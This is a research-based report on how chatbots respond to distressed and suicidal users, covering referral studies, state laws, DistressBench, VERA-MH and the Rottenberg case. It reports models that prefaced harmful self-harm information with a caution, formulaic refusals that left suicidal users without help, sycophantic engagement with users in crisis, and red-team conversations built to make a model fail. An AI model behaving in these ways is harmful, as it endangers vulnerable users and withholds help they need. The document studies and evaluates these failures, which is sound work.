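When Gemma gave a helpline, an average of 885 words came before it. Someone who is exhausted and struggling to concentrate could easily stop reading before reaching it.

The figures for diagnosis are less certain because they come from only 42 annotated replies per model. Claude's 7.1% is three replies and Gemma's 45.2% is 19. The annotator was also instructed to count suggestions of a physical illness, so a reply that blamed dizziness on a medical condition may have been counted as a diagnosis. Still, the first aid guidelines rule out diagnosis by untrained helpers, and every model offered one in at least some replies.

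### What lowers referral rates

Benson and colleagues also instructed the models to play characters, using ten descriptions copied from popular Character.AI characters. One was an arrogant sorcerer, and another was a teasing best friend with a secret crush on the user. Personas reduced referrals in all eight models, by more than half in most, and the reduction persisted when the symptoms were severe. A person who tells a fictional sorcerer that they are always sad may be acting out a story or may be using the character to say something true. The chatbot could step out of the role for one sentence to ask which it is.

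Telling a model not to help also reduced referrals in nearly every case. Under the first aid guidelines, a helper should still gently mention sources of help to a reluctant person. Six models reasonably referred less when the message followed an account of coping well. But when it followed an account of anxiety or depression, only two referred more, and one referred less.

Six of the eight models were small open models, and the other two were smaller versions of commercial models, tested in March 2026. The rates may therefore not apply to the strongest current chatbots. Benson and colleagues do not treat a high referral rate as a sign of quality. A good reply to a mild symptom may contain no referral, and a reply to a serious one may recommend a therapist the user cannot afford.

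### Bridges to other people

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots should act as bridges to human support. They surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI during what they considered a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. Most of the crises were not emergencies in the usual sense. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, while 40% had turned to AI after trouble or loss in a relationship, such as a family quarrel, an infidelity or a death.

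After the conversation, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. One person became calm enough to wait until morning and call their regular therapist, and described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge".

No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. For people like this, an automatic referral can feel like the end of the conversation they came for.

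A stock referral such as "Talk to someone you trust" fails partly because it does not address the reasons people gave for choosing AI. About a third had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared that other people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. One respondent was in crisis over a boyfriend who was their only support. Cost is another obstacle. A third of respondents had household incomes below $30,000, and Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of US adults who need mental health services receive no treatment.

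Ajmani and colleagues use a model of behaviour change, whose stages include contemplation, preparation and action, to explain the problem. A person who confides in a chatbot has recognised that they need help but may not be ready to phone a stranger. The chatbot can prepare them by asking who in their life might be supportive, practising the conversation with them or finding a local service. One advocate suggested asking whether the user has somewhere to go, or someone to turn to, the next day. Another advocate had built an online quiz about sexually transmitted infections in which each question also taught people something about getting tested. By the end, users knew more about the clinic and had a reason to go.

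Users may go on preparing to contact human help indefinitely, especially when the chatbot is pleasant to talk to and the phone call is not. If a chatbot helps a user practise the same conversation every evening for a month, the practice has become a substitute for the conversation. Each round of preparation should therefore end with a small step that the user can take at a definite time.

The complaint that referrals feel dismissive does not show that chatbots should refer less, since someone who needs a doctor may dislike hearing so from anyone. The complaint is strongest when a chatbot repeats a referral that the user has already answered, or gives one instead of a reply. Lack of access is a more serious problem because better wording cannot make care available. When a person has no affordable service nearby, the chatbot should admit that the options are poor and help with those that remain,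 such as joining a waiting list or asking a friend to visit.

### Whether people follow referrals

There is little evidence on whether users act on a chatbot's referral. The results of Ajmani and colleagues' survey are encouraging for professional care, but without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the people who called a therapist would have done so anyway. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, whose readers are probably more open to seeking help than most people. The absence of helpline calls is hard to interpret because the survey did not establish how many respondents had been given a number.

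Research on other technology gives some reason to doubt that users will contact a crisis line just because a chatbot shows them the number. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that crisis lines help the people who contact them, but few people do so when a search engine or website displays the number without any connection to their situation.

The evidence is also thin for human helpers. In Mental Health First Aid's *2018 MHFA Research Summary*, a paper on pharmacists notes a lack of evidence that people seek more help after a trained first aider has assisted them. Bond and colleagues mention an evaluation in which some people who had downloaded the guidelines said the person they supported later got professional help, but this is weak evidence of an effect.

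In a useful trial, researchers would randomly give users either a stock referral or one fitted to their situation, then ask a month later whether they had contacted anyone and whether it had helped. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for fitted referrals depends mostly on clinical judgement and on what users say put them off.

### What California and New York require

California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services, but only when they show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

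California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. Operators must also publish their protocols online, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

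According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, chatbot operators in California must report each year, starting 1 July 2027, how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. They do not have to report whether anyone contacted a service. A company could therefore double its figure by showing the notice more readily, without helping any more people.

California's law on chatbots now extends beyond SB 243. In September 2026 the governor signed a set of child protection laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

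New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the national 988 line. Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* reports that the state's attorney general enforces the law and that penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

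The New York law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets this definition to include chatbots that act as companions even if they weren't built to. The law exempts customer service bots and productivity tools.

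A user who has slept badly for five weeks and has no thoughts of suicide or self-harm does not trigger either state's referral requirement. Developers have to decide for themselves when to refer someone in ordinary distress to a doctor.

### What OpenAI offers

ChatGPT displays local helplines and may suggest talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can also alert someone the user has chosen. The company began to release it in May 2026. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves.

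Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the staff agree with the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in on the user, but no part of the chat. Parents whose account is linked to their teenager's can receive similar alerts.

Users are warned before their contact is notified, which gives them a chance to reach out in their own words. The limited message also protects some of their privacy, although OpenAI's reviewers may read the conversation. The feature is no use to someone who has nobody to nominate, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often contacts respond or whether users are better off.

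Trusted Contact also does nothing for distress that falls short of a serious safety concern. But OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* offers sample wording for asking someone to take on the role, which begins by admitting that it can be hard to ask for help directly. A chatbot could help any lonely or worn-out user write a similar message to a friend, well before any safety concern arises.

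### Rewriting a stock referral

Suppose the user whose manager criticised them returns three weeks later: "I'm still not sleeping, and I've called in sick four times since that meeting. I don't know what's wrong with me." The chatbot asks about thoughts of suicide, and the user has none. A stock referral would be:

"I'm sorry you're going through this. You don't have to face it alone. You could talk to a mental health professional or someone you trust."

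The user has now slept badly for five weeks and is missing work, so both of the first aid criteria support a referral. But this one gives no reason for it and leaves the user to work out whom to contact, how and when. It also sounds like a goodbye. A better version would be:

"Five weeks of bad sleep would wear anyone down, and now you're missing work because of it. That's a good reason to see a doctor, who can look for the cause and talk about treatment. You could call the office when it opens tomorrow and say, 'I've slept badly for five weeks and I've missed four days of work.' Shall we write down what else to tell them? We can keep working on the problem with your manager too."

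The chatbot gives a reason based on facts the user supplied and does not guess at a disorder, even though the user almost invited it to. The first step includes a time, a place to call and an opening sentence, which matters to someone too tired to think of one. The chatbot offers only support it can give in the same conversation.

If the user answers "I can't afford a doctor", the chatbot should ask where they live instead of repeating the advice. It should then look for a free or low-cost clinic that would accept them and help them find out how to register.

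If the user says, "So you're passing me on to someone else," the chatbot can reply, "I'm happy to keep talking about this. But I can't examine you or treat five weeks of lost sleep, and a doctor can. What worries you about calling?" The user may be afraid that their manager will find out, in which case the chatbot can help them ask the doctor's office what stays confidential. If they still don't want to call, the chatbot should accept that for now and ask what would change their mind.

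Suppose the user does call, and the first appointment is in three weeks. The user deserves praise for calling, but also needs help getting through the wait. The chatbot can suggest asking to join the cancellation list and explain which changes should prompt another call before the appointment. It can also help the user write to a friend: "I've had a rough month and I'm not sleeping. Could you come round on Thursday?"

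## Responding to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm

Unlike the user waiting three weeks for a doctor's appointment, who had no thoughts of suicide, a user who has them may not stay safe through the night. According to OpenAI's data, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. With 900 million users, that would be about 1.35 million people, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). California and New York require companion chatbots to refer such users to a crisis service, but a good reply includes more than a phone number.

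### What helps callers to a crisis line

The closest human comparison is a crisis line, where a stranger has to judge the danger and respond to it within one conversation. In a 2007 study, Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US helplines and rated what the helpers did and how the callers changed. For 1,431 crisis calls, they compared the helpers' behaviour with the outcomes.

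Calls tended to turn out better when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive, and made good contact with the caller. Collaborative problem solving, in which the helper finds out about the problem and works towards a plan with the caller, was also linked to better outcomes. Active listening, in which the helper mainly reflects back what callers say so that they can find their own way forward, was not.

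Elliott and colleagues similarly found that clients do better with empathic therapists, but not with therapists who use more reflections. Listening still matters, because a helper who hasn't listened cannot solve the right problem. Helpers may also have resorted to reflection with the callers who were hardest to help. The study measured only short-term outcomes, so it cannot show which callers were safer a month later.

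Human helpers did not always set a high standard. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), which covers 2,611 monitored calls to 14 centres, reports that the quality of help varied greatly between centres and that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk. A crisis line can reach people in the hours or minutes before they act, but the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* (2016) warns that a line loses this advantage if its staff are reluctant to ask persistently about suicidal thoughts.

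For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called the US national line. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since the call.

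Callers rated how well the counsellor had connected with them, worked with them on their problems, and assessed and managed their safety. Higher ratings in each area were associated with a more helpful call and fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. Hindsight may explain part of this association, because callers whose suicidal thoughts had returned by the interview might remember the counsellor less favourably.

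Among callers who had worked out a plan with the counsellor for any future crisis, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without a plan. Receiving a referral to mental health services had no significant relation to any outcome, which suggests that a referral cannot replace the rest of the conversation. But these callers were already talking to a trained person, and chatbot users are not, so the result does not justify a chatbot leaving out a referral.

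The study had no comparison group. Counsellors also did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the results provide little evidence about the most dangerous calls.

Gould and colleagues also cite an evaluation of the Veterans Crisis Line in which callers said what had helped most. The callers named both a solution to the problem they had called about and the feeling that someone cared, listened and understood.

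Suicidal callers can still be in danger after a crisis call has made them feel better. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and found that their suicidality fell significantly during the call. Callers' hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall in the following weeks, but their intent to die did not. Their intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Helpers therefore have good reason to ask about safety again before the call ends.

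### Safety plans

A safety plan is a short personal list of what to do when suicidal thoughts return. The person and a helper write it together during a calmer moment. It usually covers:

- the warning signs that a crisis is starting
- things the person can do alone to cope
- people who can offer support
- professionals and emergency services to contact
- ways to keep anything dangerous out of reach

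With a plan, the person can start with what they can do alone and turn to other people if that doesn't work. The plan gives them a name, a number and a first step to use when thinking clearly may be difficult, which is more specific than "get help if it gets worse."

Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied safety planning in nine emergency departments for US military veterans. In five of them, patients who came in with a suicide-related concern but did not need hospital admission made a safety plan and later received at least two phone calls. Staff used the calls to check the patient's risk, revise the plan and encourage treatment. The other four departments gave their usual care.

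Over the next six months, 3.03% of the 1,186 patients with plans and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the 454 who received usual care. Patients with plans also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

This study compared hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. The patients were about 47 on average, and nearly nine in ten were men. The article also cites a randomised trial in eight emergency departments, where more screening and safety planning for adults reduced later suicides and suicide-related health visits by 43%.

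The evidence is weaker for young people and for safety plans without follow-up. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of safety planning used alone. They showed no measurable reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts, and all five had a moderate to high risk of bias. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety plans seem to work better alongside follow-up calls or coordinated care.

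A chatbot could help someone write a safety plan, but these studies do not show that the plan would protect them. In Stanley and colleagues' study, clinicians wrote the plans with patients, and someone phoned them afterwards. If a chatbot cannot start a conversation, it should help the user choose a person who will check on them.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 recent models respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. Most users state their distress openly, but about a quarter only hint at it.

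Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 6,901 criteria in total. A language model drafted most of them from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added many of their own, and gave each a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. Three LLM judges decide by majority vote whether the model's final reply meets each criterion. The score is

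S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of a criterion and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not.

As an example, imagine that the user with the critical manager gives a different answer when the chatbot asks whether they mean the job or have thoughts of ending their life: "Both, I suppose. My family would be better off without me." The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry you're in this much pain, and I'm glad you told me you're having thoughts of suicide. Please call or text 988 to talk to a crisis counsellor." An invented rubric might score the reply like this:

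| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the suicidal thoughts | Identification | 18 | Yes |
| Shows compassion without agreeing that the family would be better off | Compassion | 12 | Yes |
| Gives the 988 number | Resources | 20 | Yes |
| Urges the user to contact someone who can be with them tonight | Resources | 15 | No |
| Offers a step that could ease the distress now | De-escalation | 10 | No |
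| Says that the chatbot is not a clinician | Disclaimers | 5 | No |

The reply earns 50 of 80 points (62.5%). It recognises the crisis and gives a useful phone number, but it leaves the user to make a decision alone.

The judges applied the criteria much as clinicians did. Their average kappa with three clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians themselves.

### Compassion without enough help

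The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%. The clinicians' own model replies earned 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote them, so that figure is not a fair measure of human performance. These are the models' scores in each of the seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
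|---|---|---|---|
| Moralisation | Avoids shaming or talking down to the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmlessness | Contains no dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | Shows empathy without sycophancy | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | Recognises the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources | Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | Offers steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
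| Disclaimers | Says it is not a clinician or a replacement for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best when they only had to avoid harmful or condescending statements, and much worse at de-escalation, which required giving the user something to do. Several models met more than 85% of the compassion criteria but fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria. A user may feel understood by such a reply but still not know how to get through the immediate crisis.

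The low score for disclaimers is less worrying. (One sentence in the paper gives the median as 83.3%, but this is a misprint.) The model that drafted the rubrics included a disclaimer criterion in every one, whether or not the situation called for it, and the clinicians reduced its share of the total weight to about 5%. A user in crisis needs to know that the chatbot cannot send help, but a general statement that it is not a therapist may matter less.

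Replies scored about the same on average when the user was planning to harm themselves (70.0%) as when they were acting on it (71.9%). Of the 23 types of situation, self-injury without suicidal intent had the lowest average score, at 62.8%.

Claude Fable 5's final reply was empty in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated and 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. A filter probably caused this, though Rein and colleagues could not determine whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty final reply in 1.7% of attempts. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have counted these empty replies as safe.

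### The recognition-action gap

The recognition-action gap is the share of conversations with a recognised crisis in which the reply misses at least one required resource action. A crisis counts as recognised only if the final reply meets every identification criterion. Across all 25 models, 36,337 scored conversations had a recognised crisis, and the reply missed a required resource action in 12,824 of them (35.3%). The gap was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

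It would be wrong to conclude that chatbots leave a third of suicidal users without help. The invented reply above would fall into the gap because it does not urge the user to contact someone nearby, even though it gives the 988 number. Rein and colleagues therefore examined 200 randomly chosen conversations from the gap:

| What the conversation contained | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, in any reply | 94.5% |
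| Some route to human help, in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, in any reply | 77.0% |
| No route suited to the user's level of risk | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, about 2% of all recognised crises ended without any suggestion of human help, and about 3% ended without one that suited the danger. Both shares are much smaller than 35.3%, but the people involved had told a chatbot that they were at risk. In the rest of the gap, the help was often generic or incomplete. The smaller percentages are approximate because a language model did the first round of coding and a researcher checked 20 of the 200 conversations.

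Some conversations also count as failures only because the scoring covers just the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations examined, an earlier reply had suggested human help but the last one did not. The user could scroll back to the earlier suggestion, but someone in acute distress might not. A chatbot can avoid this by briefly repeating the most urgent step while the danger continues.

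### Models that preferred their own incomplete replies

Rein and colleagues next tested whether the models had left out these actions because they could not distinguish complete replies from incomplete ones. They gave 22 of the models their own failed replies alongside clinicians' replies that met the missing criterion, without saying who wrote which. Each model chose the better message. In a separate comparison, they gave the model the criterion, and it identified which reply met it.

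The models could usually apply a criterion once they had seen it. But 85.0% of the weight they lost came from cases in which a model could identify the reply that met the criterion and still did not prefer it. Only 4.1% came from cases in which it could not tell the two replies apart. Even when the two replies were similar in length, the models chose their own reply 92.8% of the time.

This preference may be partly about style, since the alternative won 10.4% of choices when a clinician wrote it and 34.0% when another model did. Some omissions may also have been defensible, because clinicians can disagree about how much to include in one message. Still, developers can't rely on a model to notice a missing action by rereading its draft and asking whether it is good. A specific question, such as "Does this reply tell the user whom to contact tonight?", is more likely to expose the omission.

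### What a high score can miss

DistressBench tends to reward longer replies, because each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, while the typical model wrote 320. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize length too heavily, since crisis contacts and a safety plan take up space. But a frightened person may not read 747 words, and the rubric gives no credit for putting the most urgent sentence first. The recognition-action gap was similar for short and long replies.

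The users were also fictional, and their messages were fixed in advance. If a model asked "Are you safe right now?", the next message might not answer the question, so the test cannot show how well a model would respond to the answer. None of the seven dimensions specifically covers asking questions, although that is how a crisis counsellor would find out how serious the danger is.

The criteria for resources assume the user is in the United States. If a model gives the crisis number 988 to someone in another country, the number may not work there.

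There is only weak evidence that a higher score means better care overall. Clinicians said whether they were willing to send each of 492 replies. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria and the others met 58.2%, but the clinicians barely agreed on which ones to send.

### When the user only hints at danger

Users at risk do not always say so, and may ask for a fact without explaining why they want it. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports an audit of five models using 2,046 user messages from public mental health datasets, including many of this kind. Each model answered every message three times. An LLM judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience had helped to write.

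Few replies were harmful overall, from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok-4-fast, but most of the messages did not involve a crisis. The models differed more on messages that did. For messages about self-harm, 17.51% of Grok-4-fast's replies were harmful, compared with 4.80% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.92% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

All five models had difficulty with indirect questions. When a user asked for facts without stating a reason, the models were more likely to answer neutrally, sometimes with dangerous information, even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. Some replies from Grok-4-fast and Llama-4-Scout opened with a caution or suggested seeing a professional, then supplied the harmful information. A reviewer who checked only for a referral might have passed these replies.

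Suppose a user has written about feeling hopeless and then asks a factual question whose answer could help them hurt themselves. A good reply would leave out that information and ask about the reason: "I'm worried about why you're asking. Are you thinking about hurting yourself or ending your life?" This may be briefly awkward for a user who was only curious, but it lets a user who is in danger say so.

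GPT-4o-mini usually failed in a safer but still unhelpful way. It often responded to suicidal thoughts by saying it was sorry but could not provide the help the person needed, then gave general advice to see a professional. The empathy is formulaic, though the user may have just told someone for the first time, and the opening sounds like a rejection. About 27% of its replies to suicidal thoughts received middling scores.

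GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and was also one of the five models tested. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since its own replies had the lowest average score. Its ratings were within one point of the human experts' in 84% of cases, while the experts were within one point of each other in 95%. The models were all released in 2024 or 2025, so the rates do not describe current products. The audit is more useful as a warning to test indirect questions separately from open disclosures.

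### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Neither of these tests follows a person who confides in a chatbot for months. DistressBench has a supplement of 20 conversations, each with about 40 exchanges, in which testers deliberately tried to make one model fail. The model made at least one serious failure in 18 of them, most commonly sycophantic engagement with a user in crisis. People seeking help behave differently from these testers, but their conversations can also last much longer.

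Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, talked for months to ChatGPT, which played the role of a therapist named Harry. In autumn 2024 she told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents and closest friend had not known how serious her condition was, and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop, and Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

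ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. NPR concludes from the log that the chatbot failed to connect her with a person trained to assess the risk and get her into care. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that anyone who intends to die by suicide needs to be connected with such a person.

Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is possible, because a private listener who is always available can make it easier to tell nobody else. But it is unclear from the log whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist or kept her thoughts to herself without ChatGPT. The case does not establish that the chatbot caused her death or that a different reply would have prevented it.

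Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, and Reiley, a journalist, now campaigns for changes to AI products. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs, including those that emerge over time. OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts did not exist when Rottenberg was using ChatGPT.

Whatever effect the chatbot had, the case shows that a suicidal person can have access to a therapist, a close friend and a crisis line and still tell none of them. A chatbot should therefore ask who else knows about the suicidal thoughts. If nobody does, it should make telling one person the next task, and follow up in later conversations if the product keeps a record of earlier ones.

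### The order of a sound reply

Research on crisis lines supports acknowledging the person's pain, asking directly about safety, giving immediate help and staying engaged. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes World Health Organization guidance that similarly combines non-judgemental support with practical steps towards safety and care. No trial has tested this exact sequence in a chatbot.

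A better first reply to the user who said their family would be better off without them might be: "I'm glad you told me. It must hurt to feel like a burden to people you love. Have you hurt yourself, or do you think you might tonight? If so, call 911 now. If not, you can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counsellor. You can also keep writing to me."

The opening validates the pain without endorsing the belief that the family would be better off without the user. It is short because the rest is urgent. The question uses plain words because "Are you feeling unsafe?" could mean many things. The reply gives the numbers along with the question because the user might close the app before answering. Both numbers are for the United States, so the chatbot should use local ones if it knows where the user is and ask if it doesn't.

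If the user has already hurt themselves or expects to act soon, the chatbot's next message should contain almost nothing except emergency help: "Please call 911 now, and go to someone who can stay with you. I can't call for you. Is anyone nearby?" Breathing exercises, long explanations and questions about the manager can wait. The chatbot must not suggest that it has alerted anybody unless the product has done so.

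If the user says they would never act on the thoughts, the chatbot should take the answer seriously but keep talking with them about the thoughts. To begin a safety plan, it can ask what makes the thoughts stronger and what has helped them pass before. Without discussing methods, it can also ask the user to put distance between themselves and anything they might use to hurt themselves.

To stay engaged, the chatbot should help the user take the next step as well as sympathising. If the user writes "I can't phone a stranger", the chatbot can point out that they can text 988 instead, or ask who would be easiest to tell. It could help them write, "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I don't want to be alone tonight. Can you come over?" Then it should ask whether they have sent the message and if anyone has replied. If nobody replies, the chatbot should suggest the crisis line again and help the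 user think of someone else to contact.

Before the conversation ends, the chatbot should ask again whether the user might act on the thoughts that night. A user who says "Thanks, I feel better" may be telling the truth but has not answered that question.

### Self-harm without a wish to die

Arnaiz-Rodriguez cites an estimate that 17.7% of adolescents have hurt themselves without intending to die. A chatbot that assumes every disclosure of self-harm is a suicide attempt may frighten the user into silence. But Arnaiz-Rodriguez also cites evidence that the risk of suicide is higher immediately after self-harm, so the chatbot still has to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide.

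Suppose a student writes, "I hurt myself again after the argument with my mum. I'm not trying to die." The chatbot could reply, "Thank you for telling me. That argument must have left you feeling awful. Do you need medical help for the injury now? And have you had any thoughts of suicide today, even if that wasn't why you did it?" The chatbot asks about the injury first because it may need treatment, and does not ask how the student caused it.

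If the injury does not need urgent care and the student has no suicidal thoughts, the chatbot can ask about the argument and the hour after it. If the student says the urge is strongest when they are alone in their room, they could plan to go downstairs or call a friend as soon as it begins, and to tell a school counsellor the next day. If they are too embarrassed to explain it aloud, the chatbot can help them write a note: "I've been hurting myself after arguments at home, and I need help to stop."

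## Testing whether a chatbot gives both comfort and help

A note to a school counsellor helps only if the student hands it over, and scoring the chatbot's reply can't show whether that happened. Developers still need to test replies, because they can check thousands of them before anyone in distress uses the product. A good test plan covers the replies first and then follows the people who receive them.

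### Score comfort, inquiry, advice and referral separately

Suppose a developer tests two chatbots on the same 100 conversations, and the user needs comfort, inquiry, advice and referral in every one. These invented figures are the number of conversations in which each chatbot gave enough of each:

| | Comfort | Inquiry | Advice | Referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, inactive chatbot | 98 | 70 | 40 | 32 | 60 |
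| Balanced chatbot | 66 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 60 |

The two chatbots look equal on average, but the warm one left 68 users without a referral they needed, while the balanced one left 44. The balanced one still failed to comfort a third of its users. A developer who saw only the average would not know what to fix in either chatbot.

Separate totals for comfort and help may not show whether the same user got both. If a chatbot gives enough comfort in 60 of 100 conversations and enough help in 60, the number of conversations with both could be anywhere from 20 to 60. The developer should also report how many conversations contained everything the user needed.

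Clinicians should decide what each conversation needs before they see any chatbot replies. Otherwise, adding tips and a helpline number to every message could raise a chatbot's score. Giving advice to someone who asked only to be heard should count as a fault. Endorsing a mistaken belief and giving dangerous information should each be recorded separately, so that a kind tone cannot make up for them.

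### Choose scenarios with different levels of risk

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, offers a model for building scenarios. It describes 100 fictional users, or personas, who differ in age, isolation, access to care and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. Clinicians assigned 30 personas a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 no risk. The personas with no risk can reveal whether a chatbot flags risk where there is none.

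A language model plays each persona and responds to whatever the chatbot writes, so the chatbot has to deal with the answers to its own questions. Simulated users can also leave if the conversation stops being useful, and many did so in apparent frustration. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each with at most 30 turns.

An LLM judge then answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five dimensions and start with the most harmful faults in each. Once the judge finds a fault, it rates that dimension as "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next. A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault. The developer can see which question the chatbot failed, which is more useful than a low score with no reason given.

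Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the test against human judgement. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, and three clinicians rated each one. The clinicians' ratings also show where those chatbots failed:

| Dimension | What the chatbot should do | Ratings of "high potential for harm" |
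|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notice statements that suggest suicide risk | 1.5% |
| Confirms risk | Ask clearly about suicidal thoughts or safety | 53.7% |
| Guides to human care | Give crisis resources and encourage human support | 49.6% |
| Supportive conversation | Validate without reinforcing suicidal thinking | 0.7% |
| Follows AI boundaries | Avoid diagnosis, harmful content and reliance on AI | 13.7% |

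The chatbots almost always noticed the risk and were almost never harmful in tone, but about half the ratings recorded a serious failure to ask about the risk or to guide the user to people who could help. DistressBench showed a similar gap between compassion and action. The contrast is partly due to the rubric, under which a robotic or repetitive reply counts as suboptimal rather than harmful, so a chatbot can avoid a harmful rating for support without being much comfort.

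Belli and colleagues later ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. They report the share of conversations that received each rating on each dimension, which gives 20 numbers per model. This makes it harder to say which model did best overall, but readers can see when a model did well on support and poorly on referral.

### How far to trust VERA-MH

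The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's α = 0.77). Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance, but it also works with more than two raters. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81, and three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

A judge's overall agreement with clinicians matters less than whether it catches the worst failures. The clinicians' majority verdicts included 106 ratings of "high potential for harm", and each of the four judges missed 16 to 24 of them. In 27.5% of the clinicians' own disagreements, one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", which can happen because a single answer may decide the rating.

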